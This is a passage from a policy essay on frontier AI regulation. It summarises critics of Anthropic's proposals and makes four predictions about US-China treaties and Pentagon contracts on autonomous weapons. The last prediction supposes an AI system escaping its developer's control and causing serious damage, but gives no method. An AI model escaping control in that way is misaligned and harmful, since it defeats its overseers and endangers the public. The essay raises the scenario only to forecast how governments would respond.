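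Critics also distrust Anthropic itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is winning it, and questions whether the industry should police itself. That is a good reason for legislators to write the rules themselves instead of adopting a company's draft. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that states should be able to pass stricter laws and that companies should remain liable for harm, but considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate" and thinks its pursuit of the lead draws others into the race.

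*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. It helps that some developers want rules, because they know what a workable rule would look like and can try it out voluntarily. But governments, not manufacturers, were the main obstacle in Geneva, and the American government has so far preferred voluntary promises for frontier AI as well.

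### Four predictions

While the current American administration is in office, the United States and China will not both accept a binding international rule requiring human approval for the actions of general AI systems, unless there is a major accident. A treaty with such a rule, signed by both countries before January 2029, would prove this prediction wrong, but another declaration in favour of human control would not.

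If the two countries agree to limit advanced AI, their first binding limit will probably be on something outsiders can measure, such as the computing power used in training, with human control left to vaguer language. An agreement to inspect how people supervise AI agents while leaving training unrestricted would be evidence against this prediction.

As long as the Pentagon can choose between several suppliers of leading models, it will not accept a contract that limits autonomous weapons more strictly than its own policy does. A single published contract requiring a person to approve each target would refute this.

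The last prediction is the least certain. Suppose an AI system escapes its developer's control and does serious damage in the United States or China, and that country's government publicly accepts that this is what happened. If the danger to the developer matters as much as Finke's comparison with nuclear weapons implies, the two governments would probably then open talks on binding limits within about a year. If they respond only with domestic measures, or blame each other and speed up AI development, then frontier AI is much more like autonomous weapons than its developers hope.
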